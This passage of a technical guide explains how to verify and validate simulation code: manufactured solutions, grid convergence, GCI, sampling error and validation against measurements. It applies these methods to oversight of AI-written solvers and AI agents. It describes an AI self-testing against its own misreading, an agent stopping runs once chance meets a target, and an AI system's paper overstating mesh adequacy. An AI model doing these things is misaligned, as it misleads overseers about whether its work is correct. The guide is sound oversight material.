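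[1/t₀ + α(π/L)²] T₀ exp(t/t₀) sin(πx/L)

The first term in the square brackets comes from the time derivative and the second from diffusion. For the half-metre aluminium rod, the two are equal when t₀ is about 253 seconds. At that value, a 1% mistake in α would eventually make the temperatures about 0.5% wrong. With a t₀ of one second, the same mistake would change them by only 0.004%, and the tester would need a much finer grid to find it.

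Veluri and colleagues applied the same principle to Loci-CHEM, a program for simulating reacting gases. They set the viscosity to 10 N·s/m², roughly that of honey, to make the viscous terms about as large as the other terms.

#### Boundary conditions

The test on −u″ = f held u at zero at both ends, so it didn't check the code for any other kind of boundary condition. Roache points out that one function can test several kinds, because the tester can calculate its value, its slope or a combination of the two at the boundary. But a function that works well for one boundary condition can be a poor choice for another.

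Suppose the program also lets the user set the heat flow at the right-hand end of the rod, by making the slope between the last two grid points equal the required value. This formula is only first-order accurate, so it reduces a program that should be second-order to first-order. With u = sin(πx), the slope at that end is −π. The errors there on the first three grids are 0.0259, 0.0065 and 0.0016, so the observed order is 2. The program passes because the formula's first-order error is proportional to the second derivative of u, which for sin(πx) happens to be zero at that end.

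The slope of u = sin(πx/2) is zero at the right-hand end, as it would be for an insulated rod. With this function, the same program gives errors of 0.1213, 0.0612 and 0.0307. The observed order is now 1, which reveals the mistake.

A poor choice of function can also make a correct program fail the test. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (Musah, 2026) describes a test of a solver for swirling flow in a disc. The solver sets the vorticity, a measure of how fast the fluid spins locally, to zero outside the disc. When Musah used a function whose vorticity was not zero at the rim, the observed order was −0.06, and the errors grew slightly as the grid became finer, even well inside the disc. With a function whose vorticity faded smoothly to zero at the rim, the same solver gave an order of 1.99 on the finest grids. So when an AI-written program fails, an overseer should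 check the test before asking the AI system to repair the program, because the system may otherwise change code that was correct.

Safeguards in the code can also make a correct solver fail the test. The US National Energy Technology Laboratory's *MMS Procedure Overview* advises testers to avoid functions that trigger physical limits built into the program. For example, a program that resets negative concentrations to zero would fail a test whose function dipped below zero.

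#### Realistic functions

Some researchers prefer functions that resemble real flows. Veluri and colleagues describe work by Eça and co-workers that used functions imitating turbulence near a wall. These functions often made the calculation unstable or reduced its order of convergence. Veluri and colleagues chose sines and cosines instead, because they see code verification as a purely mathematical test.

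Musah ran the manufactured test at 50 times the viscosity of the real problem, because the method for finding a steady solution did not converge at the real value. Using a higher viscosity seems reasonable in principle, since a mistake in a formula is a mistake at any viscosity. But a program that passes with a much more viscous gas may still not work well with air. Musah acknowledges that the test verifies the discretisation, but not how the solver behaves under the conditions it has to work in.

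#### Running the test cleanly

Large programs usually solve the equations on each grid by repeated approximation, and stopping too early leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the cells get smaller. Roy advises keeping this error, and the round-off error, at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. Roache warns that the default stopping rules in commercial flow software are often far too loose for this.

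To keep the grids comparable, Veluri and colleagues also require every part of the grid to shrink by the same factor, without the cells becoming more distorted. This is easy for a one-dimensional rod, but they knew of no commercial software that could do it for irregular three-dimensional grids, so they wrote a program that cuts each cube of a regular grid into five tetrahedra.

### Mistakes that a convergence test can miss

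Salari and Knupp claim in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000) that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They used blind tests, in which the tester doesn't know what is wrong with the program, to show which kinds of mistake the method can and can't expose. They also argue that, unlike older verification methods, the method tests a code's capabilities in full generality.

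The method has found mistakes in working software as well. *Verification of Euler/Navier-Stokes codes using the method of manufactured solutions* (2004) gives examples of coding mistakes that the method uncovered, and reports that two flow programs were second-order accurate, as they should have been. It concludes that the programs are probably free from mistakes "in the options exercised". This restriction matters because a program with ten kinds of boundary condition needs tests for all ten.

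The test also won't detect a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. Roache gives the example of a mistake that makes an iterative routine take longer to reach the same solution. He doesn't count this as a problem for code verification, since it affects only the run time.

Other mistakes make the errors larger without changing the observed order. Suppose a program always uses cells twice as wide as the user requested. The errors in the rod test would be about four times as large, but they would still fall by a factor of four each time the requested width was halved, so the observed order would still be 2. A tester would notice the mistake by also comparing the size of the errors with the theoretical value, which is about π²h²/12 in this case.

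The method also can't assess approximations that stay the same as the grid gets finer. For example, a modeller simulating the air around a wing has to choose how far away to put the edge of the simulated region. Putting it too close distorts the flow, and smaller cells don't reduce the distortion. A manufactured test doesn't reveal this problem because it supplies the correct values at the edge, wherever that is. Roache recommends moving the edge and seeing how much the answer changes.

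Testing with a smooth function reveals little about how a program handles shock waves and other sudden jumps. Roache notes that methods with second-order accuracy on smooth problems often drop to first-order at a jump. He says that manufactured solutions can include jumps, but a tester has to design them for that purpose.

Carnes (2013), in *Verification Testing for Sierra Mechanics*, describes a tool at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, that compares a user's input file with the laboratory's verification tests. It colours each feature in the file according to whether any test covers it, and identifies which pairs of features have been tested together. A tool like this would suit AI-written input files, because an overseer could see whether the agent had chosen an obscure option that nobody had verified.

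Sandia also runs its verification tests every night, because developers keep changing the code. The tests check the rate of convergence, so a harmless change in the last few digits doesn't count as a failure. A pass applies only to the version tested, and an AI agent asked for a new plot can rewrite half the program. Repeating the whole test takes seconds for a small program, so it is worth doing after every edit.

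### Deriving the source from the intended equations

The second step of the procedure is to put the function through the *intended* equation, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the tester of the faulty rod program looks up the conductivity in the code, finds 1.01, and calculates the source from that. The source becomes 1.01π² sin(πx), and the errors are again 0.0083, 0.0021 and 0.0005. The observed order is 2, so the faulty program passes.

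An AI system can easily do the same thing when it writes both the program and the test. If it has misread the request, it will probably derive the source term from the same misreading, and the program will pass the test even though it solves the wrong equation. A convergence plot from the agent that wrote the solver is therefore evidence that the program solves its equation correctly, but not that the equation is the one requested.

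Even with a correctly derived source, a manufactured test doesn't check the user's own problem. It replaces the user's heat source and boundary conditions, and usually the material values, with its own, so it would have missed the MOOSE failures in the previous section. It can find the 1.01 in the rod program only because that number is fixed in the solver and the tester took the correct value from elsewhere.

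Differentiating by hand quickly becomes unpleasant, but software can do it. Roache notes that with symbolic algebra, the analyst doesn't need to look at the source term. At Sandia, the source term for one component of a force in an elastic solid took up a paragraph of dense code. Carnes describes replacing that code with automatic differentiation, in which the tester writes the physics in about a dozen short lines and the software calculates the derivatives as the program runs.

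The shorter version is also easier for an overseer to check, because they can read a dozen lines and compare them with the equations in the specification. If a person has approved a specification like the physics contract in the previous section, the source term should come from that specification and never from the program. It also helps if the agent that wrote the solver doesn't see the test, as a later section discusses.

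### Checking the examples an AI system learns from

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, used manufactured solutions to check training data. They were training language models to write solvers, starting with examples from a collection of 71 standard solvers for eight families of equations. Mistakes in the collection could have ended up in the programs the models wrote.

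They checked the collection by running manufactured problems, by comparing results with published data, and by refining grids without a known answer, which the next section covers. For the Burgers equation, a simple one-dimensional model of fluid flow, they reported manufactured results for six solvers. Two first-order solvers had observed orders of 0.99 and 1.00, and three second-order solvers had orders of 1.97 to 1.99. The sixth used a method whose error falls faster than any fixed power of the grid spacing, and its error had already reached its lowest value. For Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through porous material, the observed orders were 2.00 to 2.01 on grids from 16 to 128 cells across.

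This is a proper use of the method, with several grids and a theoretical order for comparison. The Burgers tests would also have revealed an accidental first-order time-stepping method, because the time step shrank in proportion to the cell size. However, the published figures cover only two of the eight families, and Cai and colleagues say more comprehensive checks would be a natural next step.

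Their collection also contains a mismatch that a convergence test can't detect. One of the Darcy solvers has "geometric multigrid" in its name, but its description says it uses conjugate gradients, a different way to solve the same algebraic equations. Both methods should give the same answer, so measuring the order of accuracy can't show which one the solver uses. The mismatch wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the pressure in the rock, but a language model might learn the wrong name for the method.

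Passing these tests is evidence about the examples, but much weaker evidence about the programs that the trained models later write. Cai and colleagues ran those programs, compared their output with hidden reference solutions, and counted a program as successful if its normalised error was at most 1%. The rod program with a conductivity of 1.01 would meet that standard on every grid in the table.

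### Manufactured problems as exams

Other researchers use manufactured problems to measure how well an AI system can set up or write a simulation. *MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes, checks and repairs input files for MOOSE. With GPT 5.2, the agent raised the share of files that ran from 5% to 89.5% on a benchmark of 200 requests. The researchers also tested the agent on ten manufactured problems, using a smaller language model, Gemma 4 31B.

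The problems covered diffusion, heat conduction, flow through porous rock, elasticity, a phase-field model and viscous flow. Each prompt included the manufactured solution, the source term, the boundary conditions and an instruction not to derive the source term again. The agent had to write an input file and choose the grid. MOOSE then ran the file and calculated the error, which had to be no more than 0.1 for every variable. A separate language model judged whether the file represented the requested problem.

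The judge approved all ten files, and eight ran and met the error limit. The ninth was a diffusion problem that set only the heat flow at the boundaries. Such a problem has infinitely many solutions that differ by a constant, so the prompt also fixed the average temperature. The agent set up that condition incorrectly, and the solver stopped after 50 iterations without converging. In the tenth, a flow problem, the agent put function names where MOOSE requires numbers, so MOOSE rejected the file.

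Both failures were obvious, so an overseer would have noticed them without a manufactured solution. All eight files that ran passed the accuracy test. That is encouraging, but the prompts were unusually complete and the error limit of 0.1 was loose. In the simplest problem, the correct solution is sin(πx) sin(πy) on a square, with a diffusion coefficient of 1. A program with the wrong coefficient would produce a solution with the right shape but the wrong height, and on a fine grid it would still pass with any coefficient between about 0.83 and 1.25.

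The actual error in that problem was only 0.00016, which leaves little room for a mistake of this kind. The error for a time-dependent version was 0.023, about 140 times larger. The agent may have chosen long time steps, or something may be slightly wrong, and one run isn't enough to tell which. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a formal convergence study and plan to add sequences of finer grids.

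MOOSE already has a history of testing, so these problems mainly test the agent. A good score suggests that the agent can turn a detailed description into a working file, but it doesn't verify a file the agent later writes for a problem with no known answer.

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) is a larger test, with 645 cases from 11 families of equations. A language model is given the equation, source term and boundary conditions and has to write a solver using a finite-element library. It isn't given the reference solution, which is manufactured in most cases. The solver must run, take at most three times as long as a baseline solver, and stay within an error limit at specified points, usually ten times the baseline's error.

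With one attempt per case and no feedback, the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 54.1% of cases on the main track, which uses the DOLFINx library. Opus 4.7 passed 47.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 46.0%. When GPT-5.4 had up to three attempts and saw the error messages or the stage at which it had failed, its pass rate rose to 59.8%. Newer models have since superseded all three, so these figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

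The kinds of failure are probably more informative than the pass rates. Most language models failed mainly because their programs didn't run. But with the Firedrake library, 40.2% of Gemini's programs ran but gave answers that were too inaccurate, and only 32.4% passed every check. Without the reference solutions, many of those inaccurate answers could have gone unnoticed.

### One grid or several

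Roy lists four ways to check a code, from least to most rigorous. An expert can judge whether the output seems right. A tester can measure the error on one grid and decide whether it is small enough. They can also check that the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, or that it shrinks at the expected rate. *MOOSEnger* and *PDEAgent-Bench* both use the second method, an error limit on a single run.

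The rod programs show that a single error limit can reject a correct program and accept a faulty one. With ten cells and a limit of 0.005, the correct program would fail with an error of 0.0083, and the faulty one would pass with 0.0017. With a limit of 0.01, both would pass on every grid, however fine. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, a baseline error of 0.1% would give a limit of 1%, which the faulty program would also pass.

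A single error limit doesn't distinguish a mistake in the program from a grid that is too coarse, and the inaccurate Firedrake programs could have had either problem. *PDEAgent-Bench* suggests that the causes may include wrong equations, mishandled boundaries or faulty interpolation of the output, but we can't tell from the error on one grid which programs needed only smaller cells. Running each program on three or four grids would help to separate the two problems. If the error fell at the expected rate, the user could choose a finer grid, but if it levelled off, somebody would need to look for a mistake.

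There are reasonable arguments for the simpler test. It takes few resources, it works when the agent chooses its own grid, and users often care more about whether an answer is accurate enough than about how the error shrinks. As described above, a program can also pass an order test by converging at the right rate and still have unnecessarily large errors. Li and colleagues intend to require both the expected rate and a small enough error, which seems the best policy when resources allow.

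Computing time matters more for large simulations. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires more time steps. Veluri and colleagues describe order tests that take less computation because they shrink one small grid instead of refining the whole region. These tests neglect errors carried in from elsewhere, so a program can pass them and still fail the traditional test. For a solver that an AI system has just written, it is usually better to keep the traditional test and use a manufactured problem that is smaller than the real one but runs the same code.

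## Estimating numerical error from finer grids and larger samples

The user's own problem rarely has a known answer, so solution verification requires comparing the program's results with each other. The user usually runs the same simulation on several grids to see how much the result changes.

### Richardson extrapolation

On a fine enough grid, the error is proportional to the grid spacing to the power p. Let f₁ be the result on a fine grid with spacing h, and f₂ the result on a coarser grid whose spacing is r times larger. With an unknown constant g, the error rule gives:

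f₁ = exact answer + g hᵖ

f₂ = exact answer + g rᵖ hᵖ

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the exact answer and leaves f₂ − f₁ = g hᵖ (rᵖ − 1). Since g hᵖ is the error on the fine grid,

error on the fine grid ≈ (f₂ − f₁) / (rᵖ − 1)

Subtracting this error from f₁ gives an estimate of the exact answer. This method is called *Richardson extrapolation*, after Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it to estimate the stresses in a masonry dam. According to Roy, Richardson calculated both starting solutions by hand.

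For the heated rod, p and r are both 2, so rᵖ − 1 is 3. The middle of the rod reached 50 °C after 414.35 seconds with eight cells and 412.85 seconds with sixteen. The estimated error with sixteen cells is therefore 1.50 / 3 = 0.50 seconds. Subtracting it gives an extrapolated answer of 412.35 seconds, close to the exact answer of 412.34. Getting that close without extrapolation would take more than a hundred cells.

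The formula also shows why the change between two grids is a poor measure of error. Roy considers two results that differ by 5%. The error is about 0.7% if the method is third-order and the finer grid has half the spacing, but about 9% if the method is first-order and r is 1.5.

### The grid convergence index

The true answer is about equally likely to lie on either side of the extrapolated one, so the estimated error alone is too narrow a band. In 1994, Roache proposed the *grid convergence index* (GCI), which widens it by a safety factor Fs:

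GCI = Fs · |(f₂ − f₁) / f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

Roy gives the factors Roache recommends. With only two grids, the user has to assume the order of accuracy, and Fs should be 3. With three grids, the user can measure the order, and if it matches the theoretical order, Fs can be 1.25.

For the rod with sixteen cells, a factor of 1.25 gives a GCI of 0.15%, or about 0.6 seconds, and the actual error of 0.51 seconds falls inside that band. A factor of 3 gives 0.36%, or 1.5 seconds. (That is the same as the plain change between the two grids, because Fs and rᵖ − 1 are both 3.)

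The safety factors are based on experience rather than proof. When Roy wrote his review in 2004, specialists were still debating which factor would give error estimates that contain the true error 95% of the time. He cites two studies of the smaller factor, 1.25. One used at least sixteen grids for each of a wide range of flow problems and found that the factor worked well on the finer grids. The other reached a similar conclusion from five test cases.

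### Checking that the grids are fine enough

All of this assumes that the grids are in the *asymptotic range*, where the spacing is small enough for the term g hᵖ to dominate the rest of the error. Three grids with the same ratio r between them provide a test, because they give an observed order without an exact answer:

p = log[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / log(r)

Here f₃ is the result on the coarsest grid. For the rod, the four-cell grid gave 419.96 seconds, so the two differences are 5.61 and 1.50. The observed order is therefore 1.90, which is close enough to 2 to make the error estimate believable.

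The test can succeed in one part of a simulation and fail in another. Roy describes a simulation of air flowing over a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound, on grids 40, 80 and 160 cells across. The estimated error in the heat reaching the surface was as high as 8% on the coarsest grid and about 0.5% on the finest. The errors shrank at the expected rate along nearly the whole cone, but not where the flow became turbulent and the heating jumped. Richardson extrapolation assumes a smooth solution, so its error estimate was unreliable at that jump.

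Sometimes the result rises from the first grid to the second and falls from the second to the third. The ratio in the formula is then negative and has no logarithm, so the user can't calculate an order of accuracy. Roy warns that when the grids are far outside the asymptotic range, no safety factor is sure to be large enough.

### Iterative error and rounding error

Two other numerical errors can spoil the comparison between grids. *Iterative error* is the difference between the solution at which the solver stopped and the exact solution of the discretised equations. Many programs stop when an iteration changes the answer by less than some small amount, but a small change can also mean that the solver is converging slowly. If each iteration removes only 1% of the remaining error, a change of 0.01% means that an error of about 1% remains. Roy recommends checking the *residual* instead, which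 is the amount by which the current solution fails to satisfy the discretised equations. In his tests, the residual fell at the same rate as the actual iterative error.

AI systems can get the stopping rule wrong. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares, runs and repairs OpenFOAM simulations. One request called for 500 iterations, but the agent's configuration included a stopping rule from a tutorial, so the solver stopped after 145 and exited normally. A version of the agent that couldn't make repairs detected the conflict but left the rule in place, while the full version removed it and ran all 500 iterations.

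*Rounding error* arises because computers store a limited number of digits. In Roy's example, a computer divides 1 by 3, multiplies the result by 3 and gets 0.9999999. Finer grids can make this error worse, because the rod formula subtracts nearly equal temperatures and divides the result by the square of the spacing. Rerunning the simulation with more digits shows whether rounding matters.

Extrapolation amplifies both kinds of error. Suppose a version of the rod program that solves its equations by iteration stops too early on the finest grid and gives 413.35 seconds instead of 412.85. Its actual error doubles to about one second, but its estimated error falls from 0.50 seconds to 0.33 because the result is now closer to the eight-cell result. The only warning is that the observed order rises to 2.49, which is suspiciously high for a second-order method.

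### A faulty program can pass

The previous section described a steady-rod program that used a conductivity of 1.01 instead of 1. The correct temperature in the middle is 1, but suppose the user has only the program's results. With grid spacings of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, the program gives about 0.9983, 0.9921 and 0.9906.

The observed order is 2, as expected. The extrapolated answer is 0.9901, and with a safety factor of 1.25 the GCI on the finest grid is about 0.06%. The true error is about 0.94%, roughly fifteen times the GCI.

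The same runs failed the manufactured test because the tester subtracted the correct answer from each result, which left the error from the wrong conductivity. Here the user subtracts one result from another, and that error cancels because it is about the same on every grid. Finer grids bring the program's result closer to 0.9901, the exact answer for a rod with the wrong conductivity.

Roy therefore says that code verification has to come first. A grid study can't detect a misread request either. The result for the rod with the insulated far end would converge just as neatly to 386 seconds. If an AI agent reports "second-order convergence", an overseer should ask whether the agent measured the errors against an independent exact solution or only against the solution on its own finest grid.

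### How much an AI system refines the mesh

*AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research topic, runs simulations in OpenFOAM and drafts a paper. The system has a "mesh-independence gate", which the researchers found in none of the other AI systems they compared. The gate runs the simulation on a baseline mesh and on one refined by about 10% near walls and 5% elsewhere. If a result changes by more than 5%, the gate flags it for Richardson extrapolation or a GCI.

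The percentages are changes in the number of cells along the blocks of the mesh, according to a paper the system wrote about flow over a series of hills. In that two-dimensional study, the refined mesh had about 15% more points than the baseline mesh, so the spacing shrank by a factor of only about 1.07 on average. Such a small refinement produces a small change even when the mesh is poor. The table gives the error on the finer mesh that a 5% change would imply:

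| Refinement factor r | First-order method | Second-order method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 71% | 34% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.7% |

A result could therefore be wrong by a third and still pass the gate. In the hill study, the largest change between the baseline and refined meshes was 2.47%, in the peak shear stress on the wall. The AI system concluded in its paper that the baseline mesh, which it used for all its main runs, was sufficient. If the simulation was second-order and in the asymptotic range, a 2.47% change implies an error of about 17% on the refined mesh and 19% on the baseline mesh.

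The meshes may not have been in the asymptotic range. The average skin friction rose by 1.0% from the coarse mesh to the baseline and then fell by 0.5% on the refined one, so an observed order of convergence can't be calculated for it. The gate also refines the mesh more near walls than elsewhere, but extrapolation needs the same refinement factor everywhere. The actual error could be much smaller than 19%, but the study doesn't show that it is.

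For its main result, the system adjusted a turbulence model over 44 rounds to bring its skin friction closer to that of a much more detailed reference simulation, which reduced the typical error by 7.89%. Skin friction changed by less than 2% in the mesh check, but the refinement was so small that even a 2% change would be compatible with an error of about 14%. The new coefficients might therefore partly compensate for the mesh rather than for a weakness in the turbulence model. Repeating the comparison with cells half as wide would help settle this.

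Comparing turbulence models can cancel some of the mesh error, but only if they all run on the same mesh. In another task, the user asked the system to run four turbulence models on the same mesh, but the published table gives a different number of cells for each, from 26,960 to 38,068. The system declined to rank the models because of an unrelated fault in the output, but any ranking would have reflected differences between the meshes as well as the models.

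Still, a gate is better than running one mesh without checking the error. The simplest improvement would be to halve the spacing, or at least shrink it by a factor of 1.5, and compare the GCI, rather than the raw change, with the limit. A third mesh would also give an observed order of accuracy. Roy notes that for a regular grid it's often easiest to build the finest mesh first and remove every other line to make each coarser one, which also keeps the refinement factor constant.

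### Accepting a change between grids

*CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system that uses a larger refinement factor. A language model interprets the request and proposes what to do, but ordinary code accepts or rejects the result. One request was to test whether a simulation of supersonic flow over a step depended on the mesh. The system halved the cell width, which raised the number of cells from 4,032 to 16,128, and reran the simulation from the start.

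Both runs passed their other checks, and the language model proposed accepting the result. The code instead recorded it as inconclusive, because the researchers hadn't set a limit on how much the answer could change between grids. This was the right decision, since two runs can pass those checks and still give quite different answers. But the user had asked about sensitivity to the mesh, and the system could have reported the change with a rough error band. A shock wave usually reduces the accuracy to first order, so with the grid spacing halved and a safety factor of 3, the GCI would be three times the change.

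The refusal was also an exception, because the system usually accepts runs on a single mesh. For flow through a nozzle, Oza and colleagues support using a single mesh with an earlier study that used four meshes and no language model. The pressure at the nozzle's exit fell from 53.14 to 52.78, 52.57 and 52.43 kilopascals as the mesh became finer. The last change was 0.27%, within the 0.5% limit, but they didn't report a GCI.

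The spacing shrank by a factor of only 1.25 in that last step, and the four pressures fit a convergence order of about 0.6, which is very slow. At that rate, the error would be nearly 2% on the finest mesh and about 3% on the coarsest, the one the AI system used. These figures are rough, because such a low order suggests that the meshes may not be in the asymptotic range. Even so, the remaining error is probably several times larger than the last change in pressure.

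The coarsest mesh also agreed best with a simplified theory of the nozzle. Its exit pressure was 1.8% below the theoretical value, while the pressure on the finest mesh was 3.2% below. Extrapolating the four pressures gives a difference of about 5%, at the limit the researchers set for agreement with theory. The simulation could still be right, because the theory treats the flow as one-dimensional. But close agreement on a coarse mesh is weak evidence that the numerical error is small.

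### Numerically sound simulations with the wrong answer

Yin and colleagues built *ExtFoamBench*, a benchmark of 100 OpenFOAM tasks, to test separately three things that other tests often combine. The first is whether the simulation ran to completion. The second is *numerical soundness*, which covers stability, convergence, mesh quality and whether values stay within sensible limits. The third is whether the requested result meets the task's physical requirements and matches a reference simulation closely enough. A check with missing evidence counts as "unknown" and doesn't pass.

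The researchers tested four agents with the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Agent | Ran to completion | Numerically sound | Answer acceptable | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 72 | 62 | 7 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 27 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

EasyFoam therefore produced 56 simulations that were numerically sound but gave unacceptable answers. In 51 of them, the agent had extracted the requested quantities, but at least one, such as the shape of a bubble or the flow rate, was too far from the reference. Doubling the allowed differences still left the other agents with no accepted tasks, so strict limits don't explain their failures.

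Checking numerical soundness helps screen out bad runs, but it doesn't estimate error, because a stable run on a well-shaped mesh can still have cells that are much too large. Wrong answers could come from those cells or from the agent setting up different physics, and the totals don't distinguish between the two. The reference is also a simulation with its own numerical error, not an exact solution. Roy advises caution in checking one program against another, especially if nobody has verified the second.

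Soundness also seems easier to improve than the answers. Yin and colleagues let their system revise its written instructions based on earlier failures, then tested it on 25 ExtFoamBench tasks it hadn't seen. The number of sound simulations rose from 10 to 18, and the number that passed every check rose from 2 to 5.

### Averages over many runs

Some simulations use random numbers. In the factory models from an earlier section, for example, each run gives a slightly different throughput, so the useful result is the average across runs. The *sampling error* is the difference between this average and the one that infinitely many runs would give.

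If the results of separate runs have a standard deviation s, the typical size of this error is the *standard error*:

standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of independent runs. The square root appears because independent variations partly cancel. The sum of n results has a variance of n s², so their average has a variance of s² / n, and the standard error is the square root of that.

Suppose a factory's daily output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 parts. After 100 runs the standard error is 1 part, and the calculated average is probably within 2 parts of the true one. Halving the standard error takes 400 runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000. In a second-order program, making the cells about three times smaller cuts the grid error to a tenth.

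More runs don't correct a mistake in the model, just as finer grids didn't correct the mistake in the rod example. If the factory model left out the operator's break, ten thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of 94% for the operator's busy time, when the right figure is 88%.

An overseer should ask how many runs the agent made, whether each used different random numbers, and what the standard error is. It's also best to fix the number of runs in advance, because an agent that keeps adding runs until the result meets a target will tend to stop when chance has moved the result toward that target.

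#### Averages over time

Many simulations instead average over one long run. The standard error formula then needs care, because the flow at one moment resembles the flow a moment later. A thousand values recorded a second apart may contain only as much information as ten independent ones. A common remedy is to divide the run into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and treat each block's average as one sample.

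Recording results too rarely can make a simulation look less accurate than it is. In a convection simulation, Yin and colleagues found that the agent had recorded temperature every second but heat flow only every 50 seconds, and the heat flowing in and out didn't seem to balance. The agent resumed the run and recorded heat flow every second. Over the same period, the imbalance was 0.64% with all the samples and 1.63% with every fiftieth one. Without the extra samples, the agent might have tried to fix the simulation when the error was in the sampling.

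Averages are also misleading if the simulation hasn't settled. Oza and colleagues simulated turbulent flow around a cube and found that the average drag drifted by less than 0.1% over the last part of the run. But the sideways force was still oscillating, and the average size of its swings more than doubled between the first and second halves of that period, so the flow was still developing.

The run failed their check on the sideways force, although they wrote the check after seeing the data. The period they examined also covered only about two oscillations, enough to see growth but too few for a reliable average. An overseer who wants an average drag should therefore also look at how the other forces changed over time.

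### Comparing chaotic simulations

In a chaotic system, such as a turbulent flow or a set of colliding particles, tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose a difference grows tenfold every second. Computers usually store about 16 digits, so a rounding difference in the last digit takes about 16 seconds to become as large as the answer. After that, the details of two runs of the same model have little in common.

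Refining the grid barely delays this divergence. If a finer grid makes the initial difference a hundred times smaller, the two runs agree for only two more seconds. Even the same program can produce different particle paths on another computer, which may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. An overseer therefore shouldn't reject an AI-written program just because its particles end up in different places from those in a trusted program.

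The two programs should agree at the start, before the differences have grown, and a normal grid convergence test works over that short period. Both should also satisfy the same conservation laws throughout the run. In a closed system without friction, for example, the total energy should stay constant to within the accuracy of the method, even when the motion is chaotic.

Over longer periods, the overseer has to compare statistics, such as the average drag, the size of the fluctuations or the distribution of particle speeds. These comparisons need standard errors. Suppose the average drag is 1.41 on one grid and 1.43 on a finer one, each with a standard error of 0.01. The standard error of the difference is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, so the difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

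Running both simulations about twelve times as long would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.004, which is small enough to tell whether the grid matters. Measuring an order of accuracy requires even longer runs, because the formula divides a small difference by an even smaller one.

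## Validation against measurements

A program can solve the intended equations accurately and still predict the real system's behavior wrongly because the equations leave something out. Only measurements can show how large the difference is. Roache (2006) writes "No Experiments ⇒ No Validation" in *Recent Developments in Verification and Validation*. He was objecting to averaging the results of several simulations when there are no experimental data, an approach that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology presented at a 2004 workshop.

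Averaging several runs can give a worse answer than the best single run. For the heated rod, the runs with 4, 8 and 16 cells average 415.72 seconds, while the 16-cell run alone gives 412.85 and the exact answer is 412.34. All three results are too high because the program approaches the exact answer from above. If a real rod leaks heat through its sides, averaging these runs won't reveal the leak, since they all leave it out. An overseer faces the same problem when several AI-written models agree but nobody has measured anything, because the models may all omit the same effect.

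### What a validation experiment records

In a validation experiment, people measure a real system to test a model of it. They have to record the conditions as carefully as the result, because the simulation has to reproduce those conditions.

Suppose, as in the first section, that the middle of a real rod takes 420 seconds to reach 50 °C, while a model without a leak predicts 412. A leak would explain the difference, but so could imperfect contact, which can keep the end of the rod slightly cooler than the block it touches. If that end is at 99 °C instead of 100 °C, the same model predicts 422 seconds. An experimenter who measured the temperature of the block but not of the rod's end couldn't tell which explanation was right.

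The experimenter also has to estimate the measurement error, for example by calibrating the thermometer and repeating the test with another rod. Ideally the modeller makes the prediction before seeing the result, which removes the temptation to adjust the diffusivity to match it.

ASME prefers experiments designed for validation but also allows historical data, which may be the only data available. Old reports often omit a boundary condition that the simulation needs. If an AI agent fills in a plausible value, the simulation may agree well with the measurements for the wrong reason.

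The experiment should also resemble the intended use. ASME's example is a traffic model, which planners should test with rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning.

### From components to whole systems

Engineers cannot test a full-size containment building to destruction every time they change a model of it, so they validate models of complicated systems in stages, starting with the parts.

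Engineers validating a simulation of a car's brakes might first measure how a sample of the disc's steel conducts heat. They could then heat and cool a whole disc in a laboratory, run the disc and its pads on a test rig, and drive a car down a mountain. In the laboratory they can control nearly everything and attach dozens of sensors, so they can usually trace a disagreement between the simulation and the measurements to its cause. On the mountain they have only a few sensors, and both the wind and the driver's braking vary.

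A model can agree well with measurements of each part and still not agree well with measurements of the whole system. Hot pads, for instance, grip differently, which changes how much heat goes into the disc, and a test of the disc alone can't show this. Roache is open to calling a system validated on the basis of its components and their interactions. He also lists reasons for doubt, such as unexpected couplings and parts operating outside their tested range. He says many specialists make a good case for requiring tests of the full system.

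When an AI system assembles a model from library components, only the connections between them lack a track record. It therefore makes sense to spend a limited budget for experiments on testing how the components interact.

#### Outside the tested conditions

Each experiment tests the model at one set of conditions. ASME calls the region these conditions cover the *validation domain*, and distinguishes it from the *intended-use domain*, where somebody wants to rely on the model. Anyone who uses the model outside the validation domain is extrapolating.

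Suppose the rod model leaves out heat radiation and agrees well with experiments at 100 °C. Someone then uses it for a rod at 600 °C in the same room. The temperature difference between the rod and the room is about 7 times larger, but the radiated heat is about 48 times larger, because it depends on the fourth power of the absolute temperature. Leaving out radiation had too little effect to notice at 100 °C, but it could cause most of the error at 600 °C.

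How far a model stays accurate outside its validation domain depends on the physics it leaves out, and agreement with measurements inside the domain doesn't show what is missing. Roache leaves it to experts to set the limits using engineering judgement. An AI agent could also judge the limits, but an overseer would want to know how often its earlier extrapolations were right.

### Simulation minus data

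Modellers still commonly validate a model by plotting the simulation and the measurements on one graph and declaring the agreement "good". ASME's VVUQ 20 (formerly V&V 20), the standard for fluid dynamics and heat transfer, replaces this judgement with a calculation. Coleman's *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* traces the method to a US Navy research programme that ran from 1996 to 2000. Researchers compared the results of two flow programs with tests of model ships in three towing tanks, to find out whether the programs were reliable enough to help design naval vessels.

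The method starts with the difference between the simulation result S and the measured value D:

E = S − D

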